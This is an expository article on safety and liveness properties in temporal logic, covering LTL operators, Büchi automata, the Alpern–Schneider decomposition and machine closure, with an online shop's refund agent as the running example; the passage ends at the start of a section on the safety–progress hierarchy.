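# Safety, liveness and the hierarchy of temporal properties for agent requirements

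## Runs, requirements and the notation used to state them

Safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of requirement on how a program behaves over time. A safety requirement rules out something bad, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track. A liveness requirement calls for something good to happen eventually, such as every waiting train getting a green signal. Computer scientists have used the distinction since the late 1970s and have refined it into a hierarchy of classes. A requirement's class determines whether anyone can prove the requirement before a program runs, detect a breach while it runs, or step in to prevent one. In the last few years researchers have applied the theory to AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce requirements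 on such agents. It reports that temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, dominates the work on specification.

The example here is the refund agent, a customer-service agent for an online shop. Six events matter in its work: a customer's request arrives (req), the agent confirms the customer's identity (auth), it pays money back (refund), it answers the customer (reply), a human operator orders it to halt (stop), and the case is closed (done). Researchers test real agents in similar settings. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation, by email or by name and zip code, even if the user has already supplied a user ID.

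The shop requires that no refund come before the identity check (the identity rule) and that every request eventually get a reply (the reply rule).

Suppose an auditor reads the agent's logs. If a log begins with req and then refund, the agent has broken the identity rule and nothing it does afterwards can repair that, so the auditor can stop reading even if the log is unfinished. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar breach, in which a customer asked to return a digital camera and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without any identity check. The auditor can never show that the agent has broken the reply rule while the log is still growing. A log that reads req, auth, refund contains no reply so far, but the next entry may be one, and this remains true however many other entries follow.

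### Where the distinction comes from

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he started from a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd on sequential programs that are supposed to finish. Floyd proved partial correctness, which means that a program started on a correct input cannot stop with a wrong output, and termination, which means that the program does stop. Together they make up total correctness.

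Partial correctness requires only that a program never stop with a wrong output, so a program that loops forever is partially correct. Likewise, the refund agent is partially correct if it never closes a valid claim with the wrong amount paid, which is true even of an agent that never closes any claim. Termination rules out both cases by requiring that the program eventually stop and that the agent eventually close the claim.

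Few of the concurrent algorithms that interested Lamport were supposed to terminate, so he needed something more general than Floyd's pair. In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and a consumer takes them out. He proved that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. The proof could allow executions in which the same process gets every turn, because neither property fails if the consumer never runs. A proof of a liveness property has to exclude such executions, because otherwise a message could stay in the buffer forever. The 1977 definitions were informal, and exact ones followed in the mid-1980s.

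### Runs, prefixes and properties

A run is the infinite sequence of states or actions in one execution, written s₀ s₁ s₂ …. Papers on AI agents often call it a trace. For the refund agent, each position in the run is the set of events that occur at that step. This set usually contains one event, so we write it without braces, as in req, auth, refund. If the agent refunds and replies in the same step, the position is {refund, reply}. A prefix is a finite beginning of a run. At any moment, an observer has seen only a prefix.

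A property is a set of runs. The identity rule, for instance, is the set of all runs in which no refund comes before the identity check. A system has a property if all its runs are in that set. These definitions follow *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985).

The word "all" makes this a demanding standard for agents built on language models, because the same request can lead to many different runs. Kamath and colleagues measured how often agents kept to the rules in simulated retail and airline tasks. Without guardrails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Most runs complied, but neither agent had the required properties in the strict sense. Even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent had them, because a test covers only the runs that occur in it.

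What a property can express depends on what the states record. If they record only event names, one identity check counts for every later refund, even a refund to a different customer. *Soteria* (2026), a framework for verifying and enforcing requirements on agents, therefore records each tool call with its arguments and result. One of its rules requires every call to cancel a reservation to come after a call to look up the same reservation. The refund agent avoids the problem by serving only one customer per run, as the τ²-Bench policy also requires.

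Some requirements are not properties in this sense. "The agent could have handed the case to a human at any point" is about what was possible, and a run contains only what happened. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, note the same limit in planning. One can require that an action occurs only when its precondition holds, but not that the action is available whenever the precondition holds.

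Runs are infinite, even though every real log is finite, partly because many systems have no planned end. A service desk, for example, takes requests for as long as the shop exists. Any length chosen in advance would be arbitrary, and it would turn "eventually" into a deadline, which is a different kind of requirement. If a program does end, its run is made infinite by repeating its last state forever. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, justify this convention by treating a terminated program as one whose state no longer changes.

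When log entries are events, repeating the last one can misrepresent the run. If the last entry is refund, repeating it would describe an agent that issues refunds forever. A finished run of the refund agent therefore ends with a state in which only done holds, and that state repeats, as in req, auth, refund, reply, done, done, and so on. If the agent crashes, a state with no events repeats instead.

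Once an observer knows that a run has ended, every pending requirement is decided, so a request without a reply is a breach. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) count a contract with an unanswered trigger as "active" during the session and as a failure if the session ends with the trigger still unanswered. Repeating the run's last state forever gives the same result, since no reply ever appears in req, done, done, and so on.

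### Linear temporal logic

Sentences such as "no refund before the check" are ambiguous. In this one, it is unclear whether the check must take place even if nobody asks for a refund. Linear temporal logic (LTL), based on the temporal logic that Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, removes such ambiguity. Its formulas combine event names with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and a few temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each position of a run, and a run satisfies the formula if it is true at position 0, the start of the run. Every formula therefore defines a property, which is the set of runs that satisfy it.

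For formulas φ and ψ, and a position i, the operators work as follows:

- G φ (always) is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.
- F φ (eventually) is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- X φ (next) is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ (until) is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
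- φ W ψ (weak until) is true at i if φ U ψ is true there, or if φ is true from i on forever.

Here is each operator at work on the refund agent. In the runs, "done …" means that done repeats forever.

| Formula | Requirement | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(refund ∧ reply) | The agent never pays and answers in the same step | req, auth, {refund, reply}, done … | Violated at position 2 |
| F done | The case closes at some point | req, auth, refund, reply, done … | Satisfied |
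| G (stop → X done) | Right after a stop order, the case is closed | req, stop, refund, done … | Violated: a refund follows the order |
| ¬refund U auth | The check takes place, and no refund comes before it | req, reply, done … | Violated: the check never comes |
| ¬refund W auth | No refund comes before the check, which may never take place | req, reply, done … | Satisfied |

The formula with G reflects another rule in the τ²-Bench policy, which bars the agent from calling a tool and responding to the user at the same time.

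The last two rows use the same run, in which a customer asks about delivery times, the agent answers, and the case closes. The agent issues no refund, so the shop has no reason to object to the missing identity check, and the identity rule should be ¬refund W auth. This harmless conversation would violate the U version. U is the better choice for a shop that requires a check in every conversation, as the τ²-Bench policy does.

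The reply rule is G (req → F reply), which means that at every position, if a request arrives, a reply comes then or later. The run req, reply, req, auth, refund, done … violates the rule because the second request never gets a reply. The run req, req, reply, done … satisfies it, even though there is only one reply for two requests. A shop that wants a separate reply to each request would have to number its requests and replies and write the rule for each number.

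X also needs caution, because its meaning depends on what counts as a step. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions, so in their logs the position after a tool call is the agent's next action. If the tool's result also had its own position, X would refer to that result, and the same formula could change from true to false. Extra entries don't affect the identity rule or the reply rule, as long as the requests, checks, refunds and replies keep their order.

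### Automata that read runs

Formulas are convenient for people to write, but a program that checks a run needs a procedure, usually a finite automaton. A finite automaton has finitely many states, a start state, and rules that determine the next state from the current state and input. It accepts a finite sequence of inputs if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Xiao and colleagues turn each of their requirements into automata of this sort and use them to block actions during a session and to evaluate recorded ones.

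An infinite run has no final state to check, so a Büchi automaton has the same parts as a finite automaton but accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The reply rule needs only two states, "clear" and "waiting", with "clear" as the start state and the only accepting one. A request without a reply in the same step moves the automaton from "clear" to "waiting", and a reply moves it back. Any other input leaves it where it is. On req, reply, done … it returns to "clear" and stays there, so it accepts the run. On req, auth, refund, done … it enters "waiting" at the first step and never leaves, so it rejects the run.

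The automaton for the identity rule also has two states, "unchecked" and "checked", and both are accepting. The event auth leads from "unchecked" to "checked", which allows every further input. The state "unchecked" has no transition for a refund without auth, so the automaton gets stuck and rejects the run at that step. If "unchecked" is made non-accepting, the automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy ¬refund U auth. A run with neither auth nor a refund is then rejected because it stays in a non-accepting state forever.

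Mechanical procedures can translate every LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, as Alpern and Schneider note, but some Büchi automata have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, no LTL formula expresses "a reply at every even-numbered position, and anything at all in between", though a two-state automaton does. The translation sometimes needs a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same input and accepts a run if at least one path through its states passes the test. F G ¬refund, the requirement that refunds eventually stop, needs one because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. A nondeterministic automaton can move at any step from its start state to an accepting state that has no rule for refund. If refunds do stop, some path makes that move after the last refund.

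## What safety and liveness mean exactly

An unfinished log can prove a breach of the identity rule but never of the reply rule. The exact definitions of safety and liveness turn this difference into a condition on what can still follow a prefix. Alpern and Schneider set them side by side in 1985. Let Run be the set of all infinite sequences of states and Pre the set of all finite ones. Let σᵢ stand for the first i states of a run σ, and αβ for the prefix α continued by the infinite sequence β. For a property P:

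- Safety: ∀σ ∈ Run: if σ ∉ P, then ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β ∈ Run: σᵢβ ∉ P.
- Liveness: ∀α ∈ Pre ∃β ∈ Run: αβ ∈ P.

P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning a prefix that no continuation can extend to a run that satisfies P. P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so every prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

The identity rule is a safety property because any prefix that ends in an unchecked refund is bad. The reply rule is a liveness property because adding reply, done, done, … to any prefix answers every request in it.

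Lamport (2019) warns readers in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that the continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one the agent would never produce. The class of a requirement therefore depends only on the requirement. For example, the refund agent never replies after closing a case, so someone who knows its design can tell from req, done that no reply is coming. The prefix still isn't bad for the reply rule, because the sequence req, done, reply, done, … satisfies the rule.

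A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, which Lamport identifies as the last step of the run's shortest bad prefix. Recognizing the violation may require checking earlier states. For example, if a shop must serve requests in order of arrival, the violation is serving a request while an older one is still waiting, and a single log entry doesn't show that.

The good thing in a liveness property need not happen at a particular step. For F done it does, at the step where the case closes. But if a service desk never shuts and must reply infinitely often (G F reply), no finite number of replies fulfils the requirement, so the good thing is the whole infinite collection of replies. Alpern and Schneider give the example of starvation freedom, which requires that a process make progress infinitely often, and they see this as a fundamental difference between good things and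 bad things.

### Hard cases

The wording of a requirement can suggest the wrong class. For example, "the system never gets stuck" is a safety property, although it sounds like a demand for progress. A system is deadlocked when none of its processes can take a step, for instance when the refund agent and the payment tool each wait for the other to confirm an amount. The requirement is a safety property because the prefix that reaches the deadlocked state is bad. It doesn't guarantee progress, because an agent and a tool that send each other the same two messages forever are never deadlocked but never finish the case. Some writers on concurrent algorithms also use "deadlock freedom" for the stronger requirement that some waiting process eventually gets its turn, which is a liveness property.

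"Reply to every request within 10 steps" is also a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen. If a request gets no reply in its own step or the next ten, the prefix up to that point is bad. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, gives a smaller example, in which a system must allocate a resource within two steps of a request: G (req → alloc ∨ X alloc ∨ X X alloc). Sistla also proves that any formula built from event names with ¬, ∧, ∨, X, W and G defines a safety property, provided that no temporal operator is inside a negation.

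The requirement "the identity check must happen, and no refund may come before it", or ¬refund U auth, is neither a safety nor a liveness property. It isn't a liveness property because no continuation of the prefix req, refund satisfies it. The run req, reply, done, done, … shows that it isn't a safety property either. This run violates the requirement because the check never happens, but each of its finite prefixes could still be followed by a check, so none is a bad prefix.

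The property that contains all runs is both a safety property and a liveness property. It is a safety property because no run violates it, and a liveness property because every continuation of every prefix satisfies it. No other property is both. If P were both and some run lay outside it, safety would give that run a prefix with no continuation in P, but liveness would give the same prefix a continuation in P. A requirement that every run satisfies is easy to write by accident. For example, a shop that wants every reply to be followed by another might write G (reply → F reply), which every run satisfies because F counts the present step. The correct formula is G (reply → X F reply).

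### Repeated and missing states

Lamport had already defined safety rigorously in 1984. His definition considers only one continuation of each prefix of a run, the one that repeats the prefix's last state forever. We call a prefix extended this way a frozen prefix. P is a safety property if a run is in P exactly when all its frozen prefixes are in P.

*Safety without Stuttering* (Alpern, Demers and Schneider, 1985) gives a property on which the two definitions disagree. It requires a clock variable to increase at every instruction. The bad thing is a pair of successive states between which the clock doesn't advance. But freezing a prefix stops the clock, so no frozen prefix has the property, and Lamport's definition excludes it. Lamport's definition also excludes the refund agent's rule G (stop → X done), because the run req, stop, done, done, … satisfies the rule but the frozen prefix req,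 stop, stop, … violates it. "Reply within 10 steps" is excluded too, since a run frozen at an unanswered request never reaches a reply.

All these properties are sensitive to stuttering, the repetition of a state for finitely many extra steps. A property is stuttering-invariant if adding or removing such repetitions never changes whether a run satisfies it. Alpern and colleagues prove that every safety property under Lamport's definition is also one under the general definition, and that the two definitions agree for stuttering-invariant properties.

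To prove that the definitions agree, let P be a stuttering-invariant safety property in the general sense, and take a run in P and one of its prefixes. By stuttering invariance, the run stays in P if the prefix's last state is repeated n more times, for any n. Every finite beginning of the frozen prefix therefore has a continuation in P, so the frozen prefix is itself in P by safety. Conversely, if all the frozen prefixes of a run are in P, then each prefix of the run has a continuation in P, so the run is in P by safety.

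Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, shows why stuttering matters in practice by comparing a clock that shows hours and minutes with one that also shows seconds. The more detailed clock should satisfy the simpler clock's specification. With its seconds hidden, however, it reads 11:23 repeatedly before it reaches 11:24, and only a stuttering-invariant specification allows the repeats. Alpern and colleagues agree that only stuttering-invariant properties are of real interest in program verification, but they call this a religious issue and hold that a definition of safety "should serve many faiths". The general definition is more useful for agents because it covers limits on the number of steps.

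Logs can also have gaps. Sistla calls a stuttering-invariant safety property strong if deleting states after the initial one never turns a compliant run into a violation. The definition is meant for an observer who doesn't see the system at every moment. The rule against paying and answering in the same step, G ¬(refund ∧ reply), is strong. The identity rule isn't, because if the log of req, auth, refund, done, … loses its auth entry, a compliant agent appears to have broken the rule.

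### Looser and stricter definitions of liveness

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness can be more permissive than theirs. If a property P fails their condition, some prefix α has no continuation in P. α is then a bad thing that P rules out, so P is at least in part a safety property. For example, a looser definition might count ¬refund U auth as liveness because it requires authorization to happen eventually. But the formula also has a safety part, since it forbids a refund before authorization, which no later event can repair.

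The argument assumes that no finite sequence of events can irreparably violate a liveness property. Without this assumption, the safety and liveness classes could overlap more, but an auditor could no longer infer from the label "liveness" that no finite log can prove a breach.

Alpern and Schneider considered a stricter definition of liveness, called uniform liveness, and discussed another, absolute liveness, which Sistla had proposed. The definitions differ in how far the continuation that repairs a prefix may depend on that prefix. Three requirements show the differences: F done, the reply rule, and a language rule for a shop whose states record the language of the session. Under the language rule, if a run begins with a message in French, the session must from some point on always be in French. Otherwise, it must from some point on never be in French.

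| Definition | Condition on P | F done | Reply rule | Language rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Each prefix α has some β with αβ in P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform liveness | A single β gives αβ in P for every α | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absolute liveness | P is non-empty, and every β in P gives αβ in P for every α | Yes | No | No |

Absolute liveness suits requirements such as F done, where a run that satisfies the requirement still does so whatever steps are added before it. In LTL, a formula φ expresses an absolute liveness property exactly when some run satisfies φ and φ is equivalent to F φ. The definition excludes the reply rule, "every request eventually gets a reply". The run done, done, … contains no request and so satisfies the rule, but if req is added at the front, that request never gets a reply. Alpern and Schneider reject absolute liveness as a general definition because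 the reply rule is such a clear case of liveness. In the 1994 paper, Sistla gives the same kind of counterexample, with requests for a resource, and adopts Alpern and Schneider's definition, keeping absolute liveness as a special class within it.

The reply rule is uniformly live because appending reply, done, done, … to any prefix satisfies it. The language rule is not, because a run that began in French must use only French after some point, a run that began in English must eventually use only English, and no single continuation does both. The language rule is modelled on a more abstract counterexample by Alpern and Schneider, who regard such a property as liveness because it requires only that something good eventually happen. Requirements that depend on an earlier choice by the customer are ordinary for a service agent, although Alpern and Schneider's example looks contrived when stated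 with bare letters.

Alpern and Schneider acknowledge that none of this proves the definition right. They suspect that any stricter definition would restrict the good thing too much, but admit they cannot prove it. They ask anyone who prefers a stricter one to produce a property that meets their condition and yet doesn't seem to be liveness. Proving the definition correct would require a prior definition of "good thing" and "bad thing" to compare the formal one with, and none exists. As indirect evidence, they point to topology, the mathematics of closeness and limits, where safety and liveness correspond to two standard kinds of set.

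In the formal definitions, "good" and "bad" have no moral meaning. For example, "the agent eventually publishes the customer's card number" is a liveness property, and "the agent never pays a valid claim" is a safety property.

### Combining requirements

A shop usually imposes several requirements, and a run meets them all only if it lies in the intersection of the corresponding sets. If each requirement is a safety property, so is their intersection. A run outside the intersection violates at least one requirement, and a bad prefix for that requirement is also a bad prefix for the combination.

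If A and B are safety properties, so is their union, which a run satisfies by satisfying at least one of them. Sistla proves this by taking a run whose every prefix can be extended to a run in A or B. Infinitely many of these prefixes must then extend to runs in the same property, say A. Any extension of a long prefix also extends every shorter one, so every prefix can be extended to a run in A. Since A is a safety property, the run itself is in A. An infinite union of safety properties need not be a safety property. For example, "the case closes by step n" is a safety property for each n, but the union over all n is F done, which is not.

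The union of two liveness properties is again a liveness property, since a continuation that satisfies one of them is enough. Their intersection may not be, and for that reason the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin was unhappy with the definition, as Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote. Two formulas illustrate the complaint:

- F G done: from some point on, the case is always closed.
- F G ¬done: from some point on, the case is never closed.

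Any prefix can be extended to satisfy either formula, so both are liveness properties. No run satisfies both, so every prefix, even the empty one, is bad for their conjunction. Using the stricter definition of absolute liveness doesn't help, because both formulas meet it too.

A less extreme conflict could arise in practice if the accounting team wants every case to end up closed for good, and the fraud team wants any case with a refund before the identity check to stay open from some point on. Each requirement alone is a liveness property, but together they forbid every refund before the check. This is the identity rule, though neither team asked for it.

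Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber raised a related objection in 1990. They argued that a liveness property should constrain only infinite behaviour, but that under this definition it can implicitly rule out finite behaviour when combined with a safety property. In Lamport's example, the safety property says that a number x starts at 1 and that every change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness property says that x is odd infinitely often. Multiplying by 2, 4 or 6 makes x permanently even, so the liveness property rules out steps that the safety property allows.

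Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991), in *Preserving Liveness*, reply that "the problem lies in the nature of liveness, not in its definition". Plotkin's example supports them. Both formulas plainly require something to happen eventually, but a definition closed under intersection would have to exclude at least one of them, and nothing in the formulas determines which.

A designer can check whether a safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed, meaning that every prefix that satisfies S can continue into a run that satisfies both. Dederichs and Weber wanted to avoid specifications that are not machine closed. Abadi and colleagues consider avoiding them neither desirable nor possible, because such specifications are sometimes the simplest and because they arise in proofs. But when a specification describes an actual system, Lamport considers a lack of machine closure a likely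 sign of a mistake.

The refund agent could easily have such a fault. Its operator might require that no refund follow a stop order, G (stop → G ¬refund), and that every request eventually lead to a refund, G (req → F refund). The prefix req, stop satisfies the safety rule, but no continuation of it satisfies both rules. Read literally, the two rules together forbid the operator to stop the agent while a refund is pending. Changing the liveness rule to G (req → F (refund ∨ stop)) removes the conflict.

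## Splitting any requirement into a safety part and a liveness part

In English, the requirement ¬refund U auth sounds like a safety property combined with a liveness property: no refund may happen before the identity check, and the check must happen. The requirement as a whole is neither kind. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topological description of safety and liveness that Plotkin, the critic of their liveness definition, had proposed.

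### Distance between runs

Two runs are close if they agree for a long time. If j is the first position at which they differ, their distance is 2⁻ʲ, whatever comes after. The distance from a run to itself is 0. For example, req, auth, refund, reply, done … and req, auth, refund, done … first differ at position 3, so their distance is 1/8. The run req, reply, done … differs from both at position 1, so its distance from each is 1/2.

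Positions start at 0, so the runs within distance 2⁻ⁿ of a run are exactly those that share its first n states. The neighbourhood of a run is therefore the set of all continuations of one of its prefixes. Topology uses neighbourhoods to define three kinds of set:

- A set is open if every run in it has a prefix whose continuations all lie in the set.
- A set is closed if its complement is open.
- A set is dense if it shares at least one run with every non-empty open set.

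The closed sets are the safety properties. If P is closed, every run outside P has a bad prefix, meaning a prefix whose continuations all lie outside P.

The liveness properties are the dense sets, which are those that share a run with every non-empty open set. The continuations of any prefix form a non-empty open set, so a dense property contains at least one continuation of every prefix. Conversely, every non-empty open set contains all the continuations of some prefix, so a property that contains a continuation of every prefix is dense.

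F done is dense but not closed. The run in which a request arrives and nothing ever happens again violates F done. Runs that start the same way but close the case at position 10, 100 or 1,000 satisfy it, and their distances from the first run are 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Runs that satisfy F done can therefore come as close as we like to a run that violates it, which is impossible for a closed set. F done is dense because, for any run, another run can copy it for as long as we like and then close the case.

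*Semantics & Verification* (Riba, 2025) compares open sets to recursively enumerable sets in computability theory. Finitely many checks can confirm that a run belongs to an open set, but if it doesn't belong, the checking may never end. Open and closed sets form the lowest level of the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets by complexity. The next level gives further classes of requirement.

### The decomposition theorem

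The safety closure of P, written cl(P), is the set of runs whose every prefix has a continuation in P. It is the smallest safety property that contains P, for three reasons:

- It contains P, because a run in P is itself a continuation of each of its prefixes.
- It is a safety property. A run outside cl(P) has some prefix α with no continuation in P. Every other run that begins with α is then outside cl(P) too, so α is a bad prefix.
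- Any safety property S that contains P also contains cl(P). A run outside S has a prefix with no continuation in S, hence none in P, so the run is outside cl(P).

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) gives the example of a number x that starts at 0, keeps growing by 1, and eventually stops. The closure of this property adds the run in which x grows forever, because x could still stop after any prefix of that run.

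For the theorem, let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside cl(P):

L = P ∪ (Run ∖ cl(P))

Then P = cl(P) ∩ L, where cl(P) is a safety property and L is a liveness property. The proof has four steps:

1. By distributivity, cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ (Run ∖ cl(P))).
2. The first part is P, because cl(P) contains P. The second part is empty. So cl(P) ∩ L = P.
3. To show that L is a liveness property, take any prefix α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L.
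4. If α has no continuation in P, every run that begins with α is outside cl(P), and so in L. Either way, α has a continuation in L.

A run can therefore satisfy L either by satisfying P or by violating P in a way that no continuation can fix. Runs of the second kind are harmless because cl(P) excludes them all. In the words of *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the safety property "prunes out the excess junk we threw into the liveness property".

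### Splitting the refund requirement

Now let P be ¬refund U auth. A prefix can be extended to a run in P unless it contains a refund before the first check. The safety closure of P is therefore the identity rule, ¬refund W auth, which allows every run with no refund before the first check, even if a check never comes.

The obvious liveness part is F auth, and its intersection with the safety part is P. But the theorem gives a different liveness part, L, which is equivalent to F (auth ∨ refund). A run is in L if it satisfies P or if a refund comes before any check, so every run in L contains a check or a refund. Conversely, any run that contains a check or a refund is in L, because it satisfies P if a check comes first and meets the second condition if a refund does.

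F (auth ∨ refund) is weaker than F auth. The run req, refund, done, done, … satisfies F (auth ∨ refund) although the agent never checks anyone's identity. The split is not unique, because either formula gives P when combined with the identity rule. A run that obeys the rule and contains a refund also contains an identity check.

The theorem splits P into the strongest possible safety part, cl(P), and the weakest possible partner, L. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) proves this in a more general setting. Suppose P = S ∩ M, where S is a safety property. Then S contains cl(P), so S is no stronger than cl(P). M is contained in L, so M is no weaker than L. This second containment holds because any run of M in cl(P) is also in S, and therefore in P and L, while any run of M outside cl(P) is in L by definition.

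Manolios and Trefler see a practical use for this, because safety properties are often easier to check automatically. With the closure, a safety checker can cover as much of the requirement as possible, and L leaves the least to prove by harder methods. F auth is still the better formula for human readers, who might conclude from F (auth ∨ refund) alone that an unchecked refund was acceptable.

### Two liveness properties are also enough

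Alpern and Schneider's second theorem is that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two different states. Plotkin had already shown this for properties that temporal logic can express.

The proof uses two liveness properties A and B with no run in common. Given two different states a and b, let A be the set of runs that eventually stay in state a forever, and B the set of runs that eventually stay in state b forever. Adding runs to a liveness property gives another liveness property, so P ∪ A and P ∪ B are both liveness properties. Their intersection is P ∪ (A ∩ B), which is P because A ∩ B is empty.

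Plotkin's conflicting pair, F G done and F G ¬done, can play the roles of A and B. The identity rule, a plain safety property, is then the conjunction of two liveness properties:

- (¬refund W auth) ∨ F G done
- (¬refund W auth) ∨ F G ¬done

After an unchecked refund, the agent can still satisfy the first formula by closing the case permanently, or the second by never closing it again, but it cannot do both.

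A specification made only of liveness properties can forbid some finite behaviour, although the informal reading of liveness, "something good eventually happens", suggests otherwise. This one forbids every unchecked refund, so a log that reads req, refund breaches the pair. An auditor who classified the formulas one at a time would wrongly conclude that no finite log could show a breach, so the auditor has to combine them before classifying the result. This problem doesn't arise with a list of safety properties, because their intersection is always a safety property.

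The theorem depends partly on the choice of model. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a paper on secure compilation, links the existence of two disjoint dense sets to the convention that all runs are infinite. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that a version of the theorem also holds for requirements that give each run a value instead of a yes or no.

### Splitting an automaton

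The closure is defined by what can follow each of infinitely many prefixes, so the definition doesn't give a way to compute it. Alpern and Schneider showed how to compute it for a property given by a Büchi automaton. They remove every state from which the automaton could no longer accept any run, then make all the remaining states accepting. The new automaton can reject a run only by getting stuck, which happens after a finite prefix, and it accepts exactly the safety closure.

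In the automaton for ¬refund U auth, only "unchecked" is non-accepting, and making it accepting gives the automaton for the identity rule.

The liveness part keeps the original accepting states and adds a new accepting state, a trap that the automaton never leaves. Every missing transition now leads to the trap. In the example, a refund in the state "unchecked" leads there, so the automaton accepts the runs that contain a check or a refund, which is again the property F (auth ∨ refund).

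The trap works directly only for deterministic automata. A nondeterministic automaton may get stuck on one path while another path continues, so Alpern and Schneider add a second automaton that tracks every state the first could be in and moves to the trap only when no such states are left. The liveness part accepts a run if either automaton accepts it.

The same construction can test whether a property is a safety or a liveness property. After the removal step, an automaton specifies a safety property if making all its states accepting doesn't change the set of runs it accepts. It specifies a liveness property if it accepts every run once all its states are accepting. The reply rule's automaton passes the liveness test because both "clear" and "waiting" have a transition for every input.

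Alpern and Schneider apply the construction to total correctness and get partial correctness as the safety part and termination as the liveness part. Unlike in the refund example, the liveness part the theorem produces is the natural one. A program can violate partial correctness only by stopping with a wrong output, so every violation satisfies termination. In the refund example, issuing a refund without a check doesn't cause a check to happen.

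### Machine closure

A safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed when every finite prefix of a run in S can be extended to a run that satisfies both properties. This holds exactly when S is the safety closure of S ∩ L. If S is that closure, every finite prefix of a run in S has such an extension by definition. Conversely, if the pair is machine closed, every run in S belongs to the closure of S ∩ L, and the closure cannot be larger than S because S is a safety property containing S ∩ L.

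The identity rule and F auth are machine closed, which means that an agent that obeys the safety part one step at a time never loses the chance to meet the liveness part. Either it has already made the check, or it has paid no refund and can satisfy both formulas by making the check at the next step.

Suppose instead that the shop's manual has these two sentences:

- If the agent checks the customer's identity, it must do so before any refund.
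- The agent must check the customer's identity.

The first is a safety property, (¬refund U auth) ∨ G ¬auth, and the second is F auth. Together they allow exactly the same runs as the original requirement. But the prefix req, refund doesn't violate the first property, since the agent hasn't made a check yet. After that prefix, the second property requires a check that the first forbids. A guardrail that enforced only the first property would let the unchecked refund through and then block the late check.

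*Machine Closure* (2020) describes the same trap on a grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and must eventually reach the top right, moving only up or right and staying out of a forbidden region near the top. Some permitted moves lead into a dead end beside that region. An agent that looks only at its next move cannot tell which moves do this, so it needs to know the whole layout.

Replacing the safety part with the closure of the whole requirement always gives a machine-closed pair. On the grid, this adds the dead-end cells to the forbidden region, though someone has to identify those cells before the agent moves. But in the conflict between stop orders and pending refunds, the closure would turn the unwanted ban on stopping the agent into an explicit safety rule.

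Designers can also avoid the problem by writing the liveness part as fairness conditions. Weak fairness for an action means that if the action stays possible from some point on, it eventually happens. Lamport shows that such conditions are machine closed with a program's safety part if every action they mention is a step that the safety part already allows. The proof describes a scheduler that takes these actions in turn, performing them when they are possible, without having to look ahead. Lamport also defines fairness as machine closure. He notes that, by this definition, requiring a lock to serve processes strictly in order of arrival is not a fairness condition, because it rules out finite behaviours that the program's safety part allows.

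Machine closure guarantees only that a suitable continuation exists among all possible sequences of states, not that the agent can bring it about. If the customer never supplies an email address or a zip code, the refund agent may be unable to complete the check, no matter how carefully the shop has split its requirement.

### Branching time

A requirement such as "the agent could have handed the case to a human at any point" concerns the tree of possible futures rather than single runs. Manolios and Trefler extend the decomposition to properties of such trees, using two kinds of safety. Universal safety means that nothing bad happens on any path, and existential safety means that there is at least one path on which nothing bad happens. Liveness has two matching kinds. Three of the four pairings of safety and liveness can express every property. The fourth, universal safety with existential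 liveness, cannot express "on every path, p eventually happens". Any tree cut off at a finite depth can be extended to satisfy this property, so its universal safety part is trivial and its liveness part would have to be the property itself. But the property is not existentially live, because a partial tree may already contain an infinite path without p, and extending the tree elsewhere does not change that path.

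## The six classes of the safety–progress hierarchy

A shop might require that a case eventually close (F done), that the agent reply infinitely often (G F reply) and that refunds eventually stop for good (F G ¬refund). All three are liveness properties, but only the first can be proved from a finite log. One done entry proves F done regardless of what follows, whereas replies could still cease or refunds resume after any finite log ends. Requiring something infinitely often is also weaker than requiring it at every step from some point on. For example, an agent that pays a refund at every tenth step has infinitely many steps without a refund, yet its refunds never stop.

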